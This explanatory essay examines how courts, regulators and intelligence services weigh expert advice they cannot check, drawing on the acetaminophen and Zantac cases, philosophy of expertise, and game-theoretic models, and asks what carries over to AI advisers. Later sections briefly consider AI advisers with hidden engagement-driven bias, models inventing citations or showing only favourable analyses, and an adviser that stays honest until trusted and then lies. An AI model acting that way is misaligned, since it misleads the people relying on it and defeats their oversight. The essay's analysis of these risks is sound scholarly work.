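# How institutions act on expert testimony they cannot verify, and what carries over to AI advisers

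## The problem of acting on advice one cannot check

Courts, regulators and intelligence services often have to act on the word of people who know far more than they do. A judge is rarely a toxicologist, the official who approves a drug did not run the trials, and a minister reading an intelligence assessment has never met the source. The advice they receive is unverifiable in the practical sense that they cannot establish whether it is correct before they have to act. Institutions have developed many rules and practices, here called devices, for deciding how much weight such advice deserves. AI systems now give advice too, so it matters which devices still work on them.

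A recent American case shows the difficulty. Several hundred families sued the makers and sellers of acetaminophen (paracetamol, the active ingredient in Tylenol), claiming that taking the drug during pregnancy had caused autism or ADHD in their children. Their five experts included Brandon Pearson, a toxicologist at Columbia University, and Andrea Baccarelli, an epidemiologist and dean of Harvard's school of public health. One of the companies' six experts, the psychiatry professor Stephen Faraone, testified that the literature does not support a causal link with ADHD, although a consensus paper he had coordinated in 2021 recognised a correlation. The trial judge found every expert on both sides "eminently qualified" but excluded all five of the plaintiffs' experts, which ended about 550 cases. In July 2026 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, reversed much of that ruling in *Rutledge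 v. Walgreen Co* (2026). It readmitted three of the five experts, including Pearson, and kept the other two out. The appeals judges stressed that they were not deciding whether acetaminophen causes either disorder.

If the judge had ignored the experts, the companies would in effect have won, because every US state requires some evidence of causation in product cases of this medical complexity. The judge could not simply have obeyed the experts either, because they contradicted each other.

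When a layperson has only one adviser, there is a respectable argument for simply following the advice. If an adviser reliably outperforms you, mixing your own half-informed reasons with its verdict will tend to make your answer worse, so you should replace your reasons with the verdict. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets it out for the case of AI but rejects it. He argues that the layperson should defer by default but treat the advice as one weighty reason among others, and hold back when the question lies outside the adviser's validated domain, the adviser shows systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the layperson has evidence that the adviser plausibly did not consider. These conditions are sensible, but they leave most of the problem unsolved, because somebody still has to find out where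 the adviser is reliable and which other authorities are comparably reliable.

The case of the heartburn drug Zantac (ranitidine) shows the risks of both obeying and ignoring an outside expert. In September 2019 a private company called Valisure told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each Zantac tablet contained more than three million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The FDA's daily limit was 96. Valisure had heated the drug to 266°F to get that figure and detected no NDMA at body temperature, according to Justice LeGrow's opinion in the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Zantac* (2025). The FDA concluded that the laboratory equipment had created the chemical. If the FDA had simply accepted Valisure's figure, it would have told patients that each tablet held some thirty thousand times the daily limit. If it had ignored Valisure, it would have missed that some pills did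 exceed 96 nanograms in later tests, though only by a tiny fraction of what Valisure had reported. The FDA avoided both errors because it had laboratories that could answer the question within weeks, but most decision-makers cannot check advice this way.

### Three things one might check

A decision-maker can check advice by examining the argument for it, its results, or the process that produced it.

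An expert's argument is usually too hard for a layperson to evaluate. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could choose between two rival experts, and called a statement esoteric if the layperson cannot tell whether it is true. Much of any expert's case consists of such statements. The layperson will also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections a well-informed rival might raise.

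The acetaminophen litigation is an example. Two studies of the same population compared siblings to remove the effect of shared genes. A link between the drug and ADHD symptoms remained after this comparison in the 2013 study, but the 2021 study, which counted diagnoses instead, found no remaining link. Baccarelli argued that sibling comparisons understate the true effect because they also remove any genetic pathway through which the drug itself might act. The trial judge thought he had cherry-picked, while the appeals judges found a reasonable explanation in the same report. All of them read carefully, but neither reading settles whether Baccarelli is right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a paper on Goldman's problem, calls attempts to assess the disputed issue oneself "extremely unpromising". Secrecy can also prevent such an assessment, even by a reader who could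 follow the argument, when an intelligence analyst may not reveal who the source is.

Outcomes are easier to judge but tend to arrive too late. Goldman's example is an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see it. The outcome can't help a person who must decide in 2000, but it can help people judge the same source's next prediction, provided that somebody wrote the first one down. Learning the right answer after acting on advice is called ground-truth feedback, and some advisers provide it constantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish, which its owner can check against the clock at every wash.

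For other questions, the outcome never becomes visible. The experiment most likely to settle the acetaminophen dispute would randomly assign pregnant women to take the drug or not, which would be unethical. Some harms are also too rare to detect. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), a chapter of the manual on science for US judges, puts the risks that regulators accept at between one in a thousand and one in a million, usually well below what studies of human populations can measure. If an agency set such a limit ten times too high, the error would quite possibly never show up in any statistics.

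That leaves the process: where the data came from, how the laboratory worked, who paid, and whether the adviser followed the normal practice of the field. A layperson can check more of this than one might expect. Official codes of good laboratory practice, for example, are detailed enough to specify the number of animals per cage, which anyone can count. The obstacles are cost and secrecy. By the time the European Union and the United States tightened their chemicals laws, in 2007 and 2016, fewer than 1% of the 60,000 to 75,000 chemicals in commerce had undergone a full safety assessment. Some of the process also happens in private conversation. Saks (2023) points out that a lawyer who has picked an expert has ample opportunity afterwards to subtly influence the expert's view of the case without having to say anything improper.

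Checking that an expert followed a sound process also provides weaker evidence than checking that the answer is correct. US courts openly accept this limitation when they admit expert testimony based on reliable methods without deciding whether the expert is right.

### Incompetence and bad faith

Advice can be wrong because the adviser does not know the truth or is hiding it from the decision-maker. Valisure's figure seems to be an example of the first, since a faulty method is enough to explain it. As an example of the second, Eaton and colleagues cite a drug company that assured investors its weight-loss drug was not carcinogenic and pointed to supporting animal studies, while rats in one of its own studies were developing cancer. A federal appeals court sided with an investor who accused the company of deliberately hiding the result.

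The distinction between incompetence and dishonesty matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. A doctorate shows that a toxicologist can interpret a rat study, but not that she will report it honestly. Likewise, the threat of prison may deter an adviser from lying, but it doesn't improve his knowledge of toxicology.

Many cases fall between the two, probably more than fall into either. Goldman notes that an interest can distort an expert's sincere opinion. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This gap could arise without anyone lying, since companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs, or researchers may have given a sponsor's product the benefit of each small doubt. Courts have long complained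 of this kind of partisanship. One held in 1843 that experts arrive so biased towards their own side that "hardly any weight should be given to their evidence".

### Who decides and who advises

In a court, the judge decides what the jury may hear, the jury (or the judge sitting alone) decides the facts, and the parties usually choose and pay the experts. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* calls the expert's role a paradox, because judges need help with the science but must also protect jurors from bad science. Errors seldom come to light, because an appeal mostly tests whether the judge followed the rules. Inconsistent rulings do come to light, and the judges in the Zantac litigation cannot all have been right about whether the cancer testimony was sound enough to hear. A federal judge in Florida excluded the plaintiffs' cancer experts in 2022, while Insurance Journal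 (2025) reported that judges in California and Illinois allowed similar testimony. A Delaware judge then allowed it too, and the state's supreme court reversed her in July 2025.

Officials at regulatory agencies decide whether to approve a product, but much of their evidence comes from the company seeking approval. A new drug usually needs extensive animal and human testing, whereas the maker of a new industrial chemical in the United States must file a notice with whatever toxicity data it already holds. Problems can take decades to surface. The FDA approved the heartburn drug ranitidine in 1983, and 36 years later the pharmacy Valisure petitioned for its recall after its tests detected a probable carcinogen in the drug.

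Intelligence services advise presidents, ministers and commanders, who then decide what to do. The analysts who write the assessments depend on agents and intercepted messages, often without knowing exactly where a report came from. Some errors show within days, as when a predicted attack does not come. Even then, it may be unclear whether the prediction was wrong, since a warning can lead to precautions that deter the attacker. Errors about a hidden weapons programme can go undetected until someone is able to inspect it.

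### Eight devices

The devices these institutions use fall into eight groups. The last column gives the failure that each group, judging by its design, would be expected to guard against. How well it does so in practice has to be judged from evidence.

| Device | What the institution does | What it examines | Expected to guard against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials and peer acceptance | Asks whether the adviser's profession has certified the adviser and accepts the methods used | Process, at second hand | Incompetence |
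| Tests of method | Asks whether the method has passed testing, how often it errs, and whether the adviser applied it properly | Process | Incompetence |
| Opposition | Has a rival expert or a cross-examiner attack the advice in front of the decision-maker | Argument | Both, if the opponent can get at the facts |
| Track record | Scores the adviser's past answers against what turned out to be true | Earlier outcomes | Incompetence, and bad faith that has shown itself before |
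| Source grading and corroboration | Rates how dependable the source has been (source reliability) separately from how likely this report is to be true (information credibility), and seeks independent confirmation | Earlier outcomes, and agreement with other sources | Both |
| Inspection and re-analysis of raw data | Visits the place where the work was done, or obtains the data and repeats the analysis | Process and argument | Both |
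| Penalties | Makes false or careless advice costly, through perjury charges, damages or loss of a licence | Nothing directly | Bad faith and carelessness |
| Limits on the stake | Sets a burden of proof, or acts in stages or reversibly | Nothing | Neither, but wrong advice does less harm |

Institutions often combine several of these. US judges, for example, decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all, and the Daubert standard they apply draws on the first two rows.

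Unlike the other methods, limits on the stake work even when nobody learns anything about the adviser. A burden of proof, for example, settles in advance who loses if the question stays open. In Delaware, the trial judge had leaned towards admitting expert testimony, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony is reliable. Nearly 75,000 plaintiffs had filed claims there, so a great deal of money depended on who bore that burden.

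### How an AI adviser differs

People already treat AI systems as authorities in many kinds of work. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* lists summarising patient consultations and assessing job applications as examples. As advisers, these systems differ from human experts in several ways that are relevant to the eight devices.

- The operator can copy an AI system. One model can advise thousands of offices on the same morning, while Baccarelli can testify in one courtroom at a time.
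- A questioner can put the same question again in a fresh session, and the model will not remember its first answer unless the operator has given it a memory. A human witness remembers, and has a reason to stay consistent.
- An evaluator can test it on thousands of questions with known answers before anyone relies on it. No epidemiologist would sit still for that.
- Nobody can jail it or sue it. The law may reach the company that built it or the professional who passed on its answer, but then the party with something to lose is not the adviser.
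- Its copies may share faults. Mistakes that several advisers have in common are correlated errors, and they make agreement worth less than it seems. Goldman made the same point about people, with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a hundred of them agreeing with him add nothing to his word.
- It does not tire, and it has no career or fee to protect, though the company selling it has commercial interests. Lange adds that some systems in narrow domains give more reproducible answers than people do. He excepts current language models, whose answers to a multiple-choice question can change with the order of the options.
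- Its reasoning is hard to reconstruct. Colleagues can usually work out roughly how a human expert got to an answer, because they share a training, and they can notice hesitation or a breach of the field's norms. Lange finds few such warning signs in AI systems. Many chatbots now display a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the user something to read, but a user who could not have checked the answer will often be unable to check the reasoning either.

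## How a layperson can choose among experts: philosophy and statistics

People relied on reasoning they could not check long before chatbots existed, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this can be rational. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needed a rebuilt carburettor. He argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, even if they could not do the research and might not understand it. It is enough to have good reason to believe that an expert has good evidence for the claim. Typically, the layperson knows that the expert has done the kind of long, systematic inquiry that produces such evidence.

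Hardwig admitted that this is an odd kind of reason. It concerns the expert and adds nothing to the case for the claim, so a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. But if people could rationally believe only what they had checked, the more a society learned, the less rational its members would become. Experts also have to rely on claims they haven't checked. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

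Hardwig concluded that a layperson may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether they are any good, unless she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He also conceded that when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on some basis that is not rational. This is a large concession for institutions, because a judge cannot suspend a case forever.

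### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman thought Hardwig had given up too early, because a novice who doesn't have either expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's are better. He suggested looking at the arguments the experts exchange, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

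A novice who listens to two experts argue can seldom judge their claims, but may be able to judge the experts themselves. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, while he leaves several of hers unanswered, this is some evidence that she knows more, even though the novice cannot tell whether her answers are right. To use this evidence, the novice has to hear a fairly complete exchange and recognise when a reply addresses the point. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because coaching produces them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

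Counting the experts on each side can mislead when some of them only repeat others. Goldman analysed the problem with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and an adviser is right 80% of the time in either case. Her endorsement is four times as probable if the claim is true (0.8 against 0.2), so the odds rise from even to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If a second, equally reliable adviser independently agrees, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If he merely repeats what she said, he would have agreed whether she was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 80%.

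| Who endorses the claim | Odds in its favour | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One adviser | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent advisers | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two advisers, one of whom copies the other half the time, at random, and otherwise judges independently | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Ten copies of one adviser | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent advisers, while five copies of a third reject the claim | 4 to 1 | 80% |

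In the last case, the smaller group deserves more belief than the larger one, a possibility Goldman pointed out. He also showed that a second adviser's agreement adds no evidence if that adviser is as likely to follow the first when she is wrong as when she is right, even if the second does not always copy her.

A novice needs reason to think that a second adviser would have caught at least some of the first one's mistakes. The second adviser might have run his own experiment, or gone through her reasoning, looked for objections she had missed and found that none held up. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no link between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties. AI models raise a similar doubt because their developers train them on much of the same text. Researchers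 have measured how far the models' errors coincide.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too. A body that awards a degree is satisfied that the holder has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so a novice who relies on the degree needs some reason to trust that body. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who criticized the mental health professions for having plenty of credentials but little scientific support for the expertise behind them.

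An expert's interests are often easier to discover, since a novice needs no scientific knowledge to ask who is paying. But interests help the novice choose only when one expert has more at stake than the other, and in court both sides usually pay their experts. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot. For example, researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding may get into the habit of overstating their results to outsiders. A novice who consults other experts in the field, or looks at the credentials they award, will encounter the same bias.

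Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of the five, since many outcomes, like the Santa Fe eclipse, eventually become plain to anyone. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still tell whether a repair worked. Success is also unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective drug out of thousands. Once a novice has identified a few real experts this way, she has some reason to trust the people they trained or recommend. But she has to obtain the track record first, and Goldman admits that a juror has no opportunity to do so.

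### Does using this evidence take expertise?

According to Dillon's *Expertise on Trial* (2018), Brewer's 1998 article argued that the constitutional right to due process requires the person deciding a case to be competent to interpret expert testimony and apply it rationally. On this view, a judge who cannot follow the science has no rational ground for preferring one scientist to another and ends up relying on their titles and manner. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, a later article on conflicting scientific testimony, states the underlying principle that a legal decision is not legally justified if it rests on an arbitrary choice of what to believe.

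Dillon illustrates the difficulty with a version of a real case. A 37-year-old electrician who chain-smokes has lung cancer, and blames PCBs, industrial chemicals he was exposed to at work. Most scientists doubt that PCBs cause lung cancer in humans. But two tenured professors of medicine, both nationally recognised toxicologists, say PCBs could have caused his cancer, citing studies of mice and a reinterpretation of data on people. If two equally qualified doctors read the same studies and conclude the opposite, it is hard to see how a lawyer could help settle the matter.

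The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar objection to Goldman's list in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He accepts that people use these kinds of evidence and often gain knowledge by doing so, but he argues that using them to settle a persistent dispute among apparent experts requires expertise that novices lack. Agreement among experts is one example. Scientists properly defer to one another all the time, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. Climate sceptics call the same sort of deference groupthink. A person has to know a field well to tell whether its members defer too much.

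Levy has equally serious doubts about track records. If a mechanic fits new brake pads and they work, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Credentials do not help much when both sides have them. Opponents of mainstream climate science, for example, could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Levy compares a novice who judges such disputes to an expert who judges a dispute in someone else's field. He thinks people actually extend trust from institutions they already rely on to new people and claims. Those who start out trusting the wrong institutions can check credentials and funding carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

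One reply comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could work out whom to believe about climate change (summarised in *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo 2023). Such a person would find, for instance, that those who deny human-caused warming avoid peer review, a fact about process that takes little climatology to discover. *Non experts* also draws on Hugo Mercier's review of psychological evidence, which found that people judge messages by the source's past performance, the majority view and whether the source had access to the facts, much as Goldman recommends. It adds that people also depart from these criteria in systematic ways. Levy could accept all of this evidence, because he never denied that people use the criteria.

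The arithmetic above also offers an answer to Brewer. A judge who knew that each of two independent advisers was right 80% of the time would have excellent reason to believe what they agreed on, even if she understood nothing they said. Brewer's objection therefore does not show that such a choice must be arbitrary. But the judge would still need to find out that the figure is 80%, and of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, only a track record could supply such a number directly.

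Beecher-Monas suggests that part of the trouble in American courts is that many judges skip the science and fall back on rules of convenience. As a result, she argues, they reject uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence. Dillon proposes an office of scientific experts within the federal judiciary, who would decide scientific questions before trial and testify during it. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, proposes bringing peer review into the courts. Somebody would still have to choose the experts or reviewers, but could do so before any particular lawsuit and with more time than a jury has.

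Levy's objection seems strongest for a private citizen following a long public dispute in which one side works to obscure the record. He says that disputes tend not to last where track records are clear. An institution is often better placed than a private citizen because it can demand disclosure of funding or have advisers register their forecasts in advance. Levy's recommendation also looks to institutions. He compares the present situation with the growth of anonymous trade, when buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation and societies developed trade associations and regulation to fill the gap.

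### Prediction with expert advice

Goldman offered no procedure for turning track records into a decision. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, takes one from machine learning. The layperson does not pick an expert at all. She averages their forecasts, and over time gives more weight to those who have done well:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
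2. Before each decision, collect a forecast from every adviser and take the weighted average.
3. When the outcome is known, give each adviser a loss between 0 and 1. A simple choice is the distance between the forecast and what happened.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number fixed in advance. A larger η penalises errors more heavily.
5. Go back to step 2 for the next decision.

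Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an event at 90% and another at 30%. Their weights are equal, so the layperson's forecast is 60%. The event happens, and the advisers' losses are 0.1 and 0.7. With η set at 0.5, their weights fall to about 0.95 and 0.70, which leaves the better adviser with 57% of the total. After ten rounds like this one she would have 95%, without the layperson needing an opinion about the subject.

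Regret measures how well this works. It is the layperson's total loss minus the total loss of the adviser who turns out to have been best. Herrmann reports that average regret per decision shrinks towards zero whatever the sequence of events, even if an enemy chose it. In the standard form of the theorem, with N advisers, T decisions and a suitable η, total regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds when losses are convex, meaning that an averaged forecast never loses more than the average of the separate forecasts' losses.

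The proof tracks the combined weight of all the advisers, which starts at N. This weight is always at least the best adviser's own weight, e^(−ηB), where B is that adviser's total loss. Each loss the layperson suffers lowers the combined weight, so after T decisions it is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is her total loss. Together, these limits give L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. A small η makes the first term large because the layperson learns slowly, while a large η makes the second term large because she overreacts to single errors. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and produces the bound.

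With ten advisers and 1,000 decisions, the excess loss is at most about 34, or 3% of the maximum loss per decision. Over 20 decisions it is at most 4.8, or 24% per decision. The typical excess will be smaller, since events are rarely arranged to fool the layperson, but a 24% bound gives little assurance to a court hearing one case. With 100 advisers instead of ten, the bound over 1,000 decisions rises only from 34 to 48.

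All of this depends on learning the outcome, because without it there is no loss to put into step 4 and the weights never change. No other method can get round this. Suppose one adviser always says yes, another always says no, and a layperson never finds out who was right. She sees the same thing whether the truth is always yes or always no, so her forecasts must be the same in both cases. A 70% forecast of yes loses 0.3 if the truth is yes and 0.7 if it is no, and the two losses add up to 1 for any forecast. Over 1,000 decisions she will therefore lose at least 500 in one of the two cases, while one of her advisers loses nothing. With feedback after each decision, she would lose at most about 19 more than the better adviser.

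Real institutions fall in between. Herrmann notes that methods exist for learning when only some outcomes are seen, but their guarantees are weaker. Sometimes the decision itself hides the outcome, as when a regulator rejects a drug and never finds out how patients would have done on it. Feedback also affects how much people trust an adviser, an effect psychologists have tested with AI.

Even with full feedback, the layperson is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as her best adviser, who may be bad. Advisers may also be dishonest. Herrmann cites an analysis in which a malicious adviser's best strategy, in one restricted setting, is to be honest until it has enough weight and then lie. The result assumes that the liar knows the outcomes in advance, and Herrmann notes that each lie would reduce the liar's later influence. This is reassuring when decisions matter about equally, but a source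 who has been right about a hundred minor matters may be willing to give up all future influence to mislead a government about a war. The bound does not help here either, because its unit is the worst possible loss on any one decision, and a limit of 34 units is worthless if one of those decisions is about going to war.

The choice of questions also affects how much weight experts get. Herrmann imagines a politician who expects her favourite experts to forecast military and cyber events well and environmental events badly. She groups all three into one category called security, so her experts keep their influence over environmental policy. Something similar could happen by accident with an AI system, however long its test record. If users mostly ask it different kinds of questions from those in the tests, the weight given to its advice will reflect skills they are not relying on.

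### AI systems as authorities and witnesses

Most of this theory assumes a human adviser, and some of it does not transfer easily to AI. Goldman defines an expert partly by her true beliefs, and it is disputed whether an AI system believes anything. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* discusses a less demanding definition, on which an expert is someone who reliably gives true testimony. A doctor might give correct diagnoses that she is too modest to believe, and a creationist teacher might accurately teach evolution. If they can be experts without believing what they say, a lack of belief would not rule out an AI system either.

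On one common philosophical account of testimony, a person who tells you something vouches for it, and you can blame her if she was careless. Nobody can hold a chatbot responsible in this way, so on that account its answer is more like a thermometer reading than testimony. The answer need not be less trustworthy for that, since people have good reason to trust a calibrated thermometer, but a layperson has to know different things to trust it. Hardwig's layperson trusted an expert because the expert had done the inquiry and held the evidence. When a chatbot repeats a textbook, the user can still trace the claim to people who hold the evidence, but when it produces its own result, there may be no such person. The user then has to rely on tests of the system or on somebody else's check of that result.

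The preemptionist view is that a layperson should replace her own reasons with the authority's verdict. A simple statistical argument supports it. Suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, at random. In experiments, rats always choose the more frequent colour and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green three times out of four, so they are right only 62.5% of the time. Similarly, someone who sometimes overrules a better adviser will usually do worse than someone who never does.

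Lackey replies that a person would do better still to follow the authority except when she knows it is wrong, which requires her to keep considering her own evidence. She adds that preemptionism is no help when two authorities contradict each other, because a layperson who has set her own reasons aside has no basis for choosing between them. Her objections support the conditional deference to AI that Lange recommends. These arguments seem right, though the exception works only as well as the layperson can judge when she knows better, and people are often overconfident about that.

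Lackey argues that laypeople should treat experts as advisers and judge them partly on how clearly they explain, how well they listen and whether they can answer a challenge. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on a colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist could not answer questions about it, and Lackey thinks she should not have asserted it as an expert. With human experts, the ability to answer questions is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to fake for long in front of a well-informed questioner. A chatbot will answer every question at whatever length the user likes, even when it is wrong. Its explanations therefore raise the problem that Brewer saw in the demeanour of paid witnesses.

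People can tell when an AI system has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. For this reason, Levy mentions ChatGPT as a case where outsiders can easily see whether a technology works. But a current model's mistakes are often fluent and plausible, and a user who could not have answered the question herself will not notice them.

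## Models of incentives, opposition and proof

Goldman advised novices to look at an expert's interests, but an expert who knows his client is doing this will choose his words accordingly. Economists have used game theory to work out how much such an adviser can still communicate. Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which a weak checker questions a far more powerful machine whose answers may be false. These results are theorems, so they hold wherever their assumptions do, but some of the assumptions fit a paid consultant better than an AI system.

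### Cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows something a client needs to know, but whose interests differ somewhat from the client's. In this model of cheap talk, the adviser can send any message without penalty, and the client cannot verify it. They found that the adviser will in effect reveal only which of several ranges contains the truth.

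Suppose a hospital director knows what share of a repair fund her building needs, while a minister knows only that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The minister wants to grant exactly what the building needs. The director wants a grant larger by b, her bias, and both know b. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual grant and the one they wanted.

Let b be 0.1. If the minister believed exact figures, a director who needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6. If he subtracted 0.1 from every request, she would ask for 0.7, and so on. But the director may be honest about a coarser question, because a lie would then move the grant too far. Say she reports only whether the need is below or above some cut-off t. The minister grants the average of the range she names, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A director who needs exactly t wants t + 0.1, and she will be indifferent between the two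 reports only if this lies midway between the two grants:

t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = 0.3.

The grants are therefore 0.15 and 0.65. A director who needs 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below 0.3". She cannot credibly divide the scale into three ranges, because by the same calculation each range must be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it, and three such ranges do not fit between 0 and 1. Her known bias is a tenth of the scale, so she can credibly give only one yes-or-no answer, whether her need is below 0.3. Jain and Roy (2026) give the general thresholds in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. Three ranges require a bias below 1/12, and four require a bias below 1/24. Above 1/4, the adviser can say nothing credible.

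The minister might do better to let her decide:

| What the minister does | Typical error in the grant (root mean square) |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the director and grants 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Hears "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", then decides | 0.18 |
| Grants whatever the director wants | 0.10 |
| Grants whatever she wants, up to a cap of 0.9 | 0.09 |

The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that when an adviser's bias is small, letting the adviser decide often works better than listening to the advice and then deciding. This supports preemptionism only when the client knows the adviser's bias is small. If the director's bias were 0.3, obeying her would be slightly worse than ignoring her.

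The information a client publishes can also change how much an adviser can credibly say. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, if headquarters publishes everything it learns about demand, the manager can credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness after weak news but none after strong news. If headquarters deliberately blurs its report, the manager can distinguish four levels in one case and two in the other.

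The assumption that the client knows the adviser's bias may not hold for an AI adviser. A minister can guess that a hospital director wants a bigger hospital. But a developer may have trained an AI system for something close to the user's interests but not identical to them, such as keeping the user engaged. The bias could then vary in size and even direction from question to question, and possibly nobody would know what it was.

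In an experiment with a known bias, AI advisers were much more informative than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the true number, a bias and the scoring rule, and had each write a message to a statistical program that played the client. The models typically stated the true number plus the bias, rather than something vague. The program had learned from other messages paired with the true numbers, so it could subtract the bias. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried more than four times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference.

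This is encouraging, but the models would not have benefited from being vague with that program, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show what they would do when vagueness does benefit them. The strongest models could produce the theoretical ranges when told how many there were. The program also received ground-truth feedback, which a client who cannot verify advice does not get.

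### Evidence that the adviser can show

An adviser with documents or test results to show is in a different position. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport it, and a buyer who can tell when he is concealing something. Using an argument he credits largely to Sanford Grossman, Milgrom proved that the salesman will disclose everything relevant to the purchase.

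The argument is called unravelling. Suppose products score from 1 to 5 on a certified test, with each score equally likely. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. The average among the silent sellers would then be 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow. Only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, so buyers can safely assume that a silent seller's product has the lowest score.

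Unravelling stops early if the buyer does not know what evidence exists. Suppose half the sellers never had their product tested, and cannot prove it. A silent seller's product might then be average, so buyers will value it at about 2.6. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can hide among the untested. Similarly, a drug company that has run ten studies can show three and hide the other seven, unless the regulator knows about them.

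The buyer's limited attention causes a similar problem. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that whatever she hasn't seen is no better than the worst item she has seen, so she isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from all the data.

Both parts of the assumption look doubtful for AI. A language model can invent a citation or a table of results about as easily as it can quote a real one, so what it presents is evidence only if the client can confirm it elsewhere. It can also run a thousand analyses and present only the best three. But an institution that operates the system can, unlike Milgrom's buyer, keep a complete log of those analyses and look for what the model left out.

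### Rivals and paid advocates

Consulting more advisers does not necessarily help when they cannot prove what they say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models advisers who each have a single clue. Lying overshoots and backfires if it would shift the leader's decision by more than twice the adviser's bias. A second honest adviser makes each one less influential, so a lie shifts the decision less and becomes worth telling. A leader may therefore do better by dismissing a loyal adviser to keep a better-informed one honest.

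Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a client who consults experts one after another without knowing which are biased. An expert who wants the client to choose the highest possible action has a reason to imitate the moderate messages of honest experts, because an extreme claim would prompt the client to seek a second opinion. To prevent this imitation, the moderate messages have to become vaguer. As a result, the client can be worse off with more experts to consult, or even with more trustworthy ones. Lu (2017) found that the advisers worth combining have small biases in opposite directions, though even they will not reveal everything.

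Opposition works much better when the rivals have evidence they can show. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when opposition could lead even a naive judge to the truth. Suppose a judge believes whatever evidence she has seen so far and is about to award damages of 80, when all the evidence together would support 60. The defendant has a reason to produce a document that lowers the figure. If the figure falls to 40, the plaintiff has a reason to produce another. The award can settle only at 60, even though the judge never considers either side's motives.

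This requires that for every wrong decision, somebody who prefers the right one can produce evidence that would correct it. Two companies selling the same class of drug would both prefer to hide a side effect of the whole class, so competition between them would not expose it. The argument also does not help much when both sides have the same studies and disagree about how to interpret them, as in the acetaminophen litigation.

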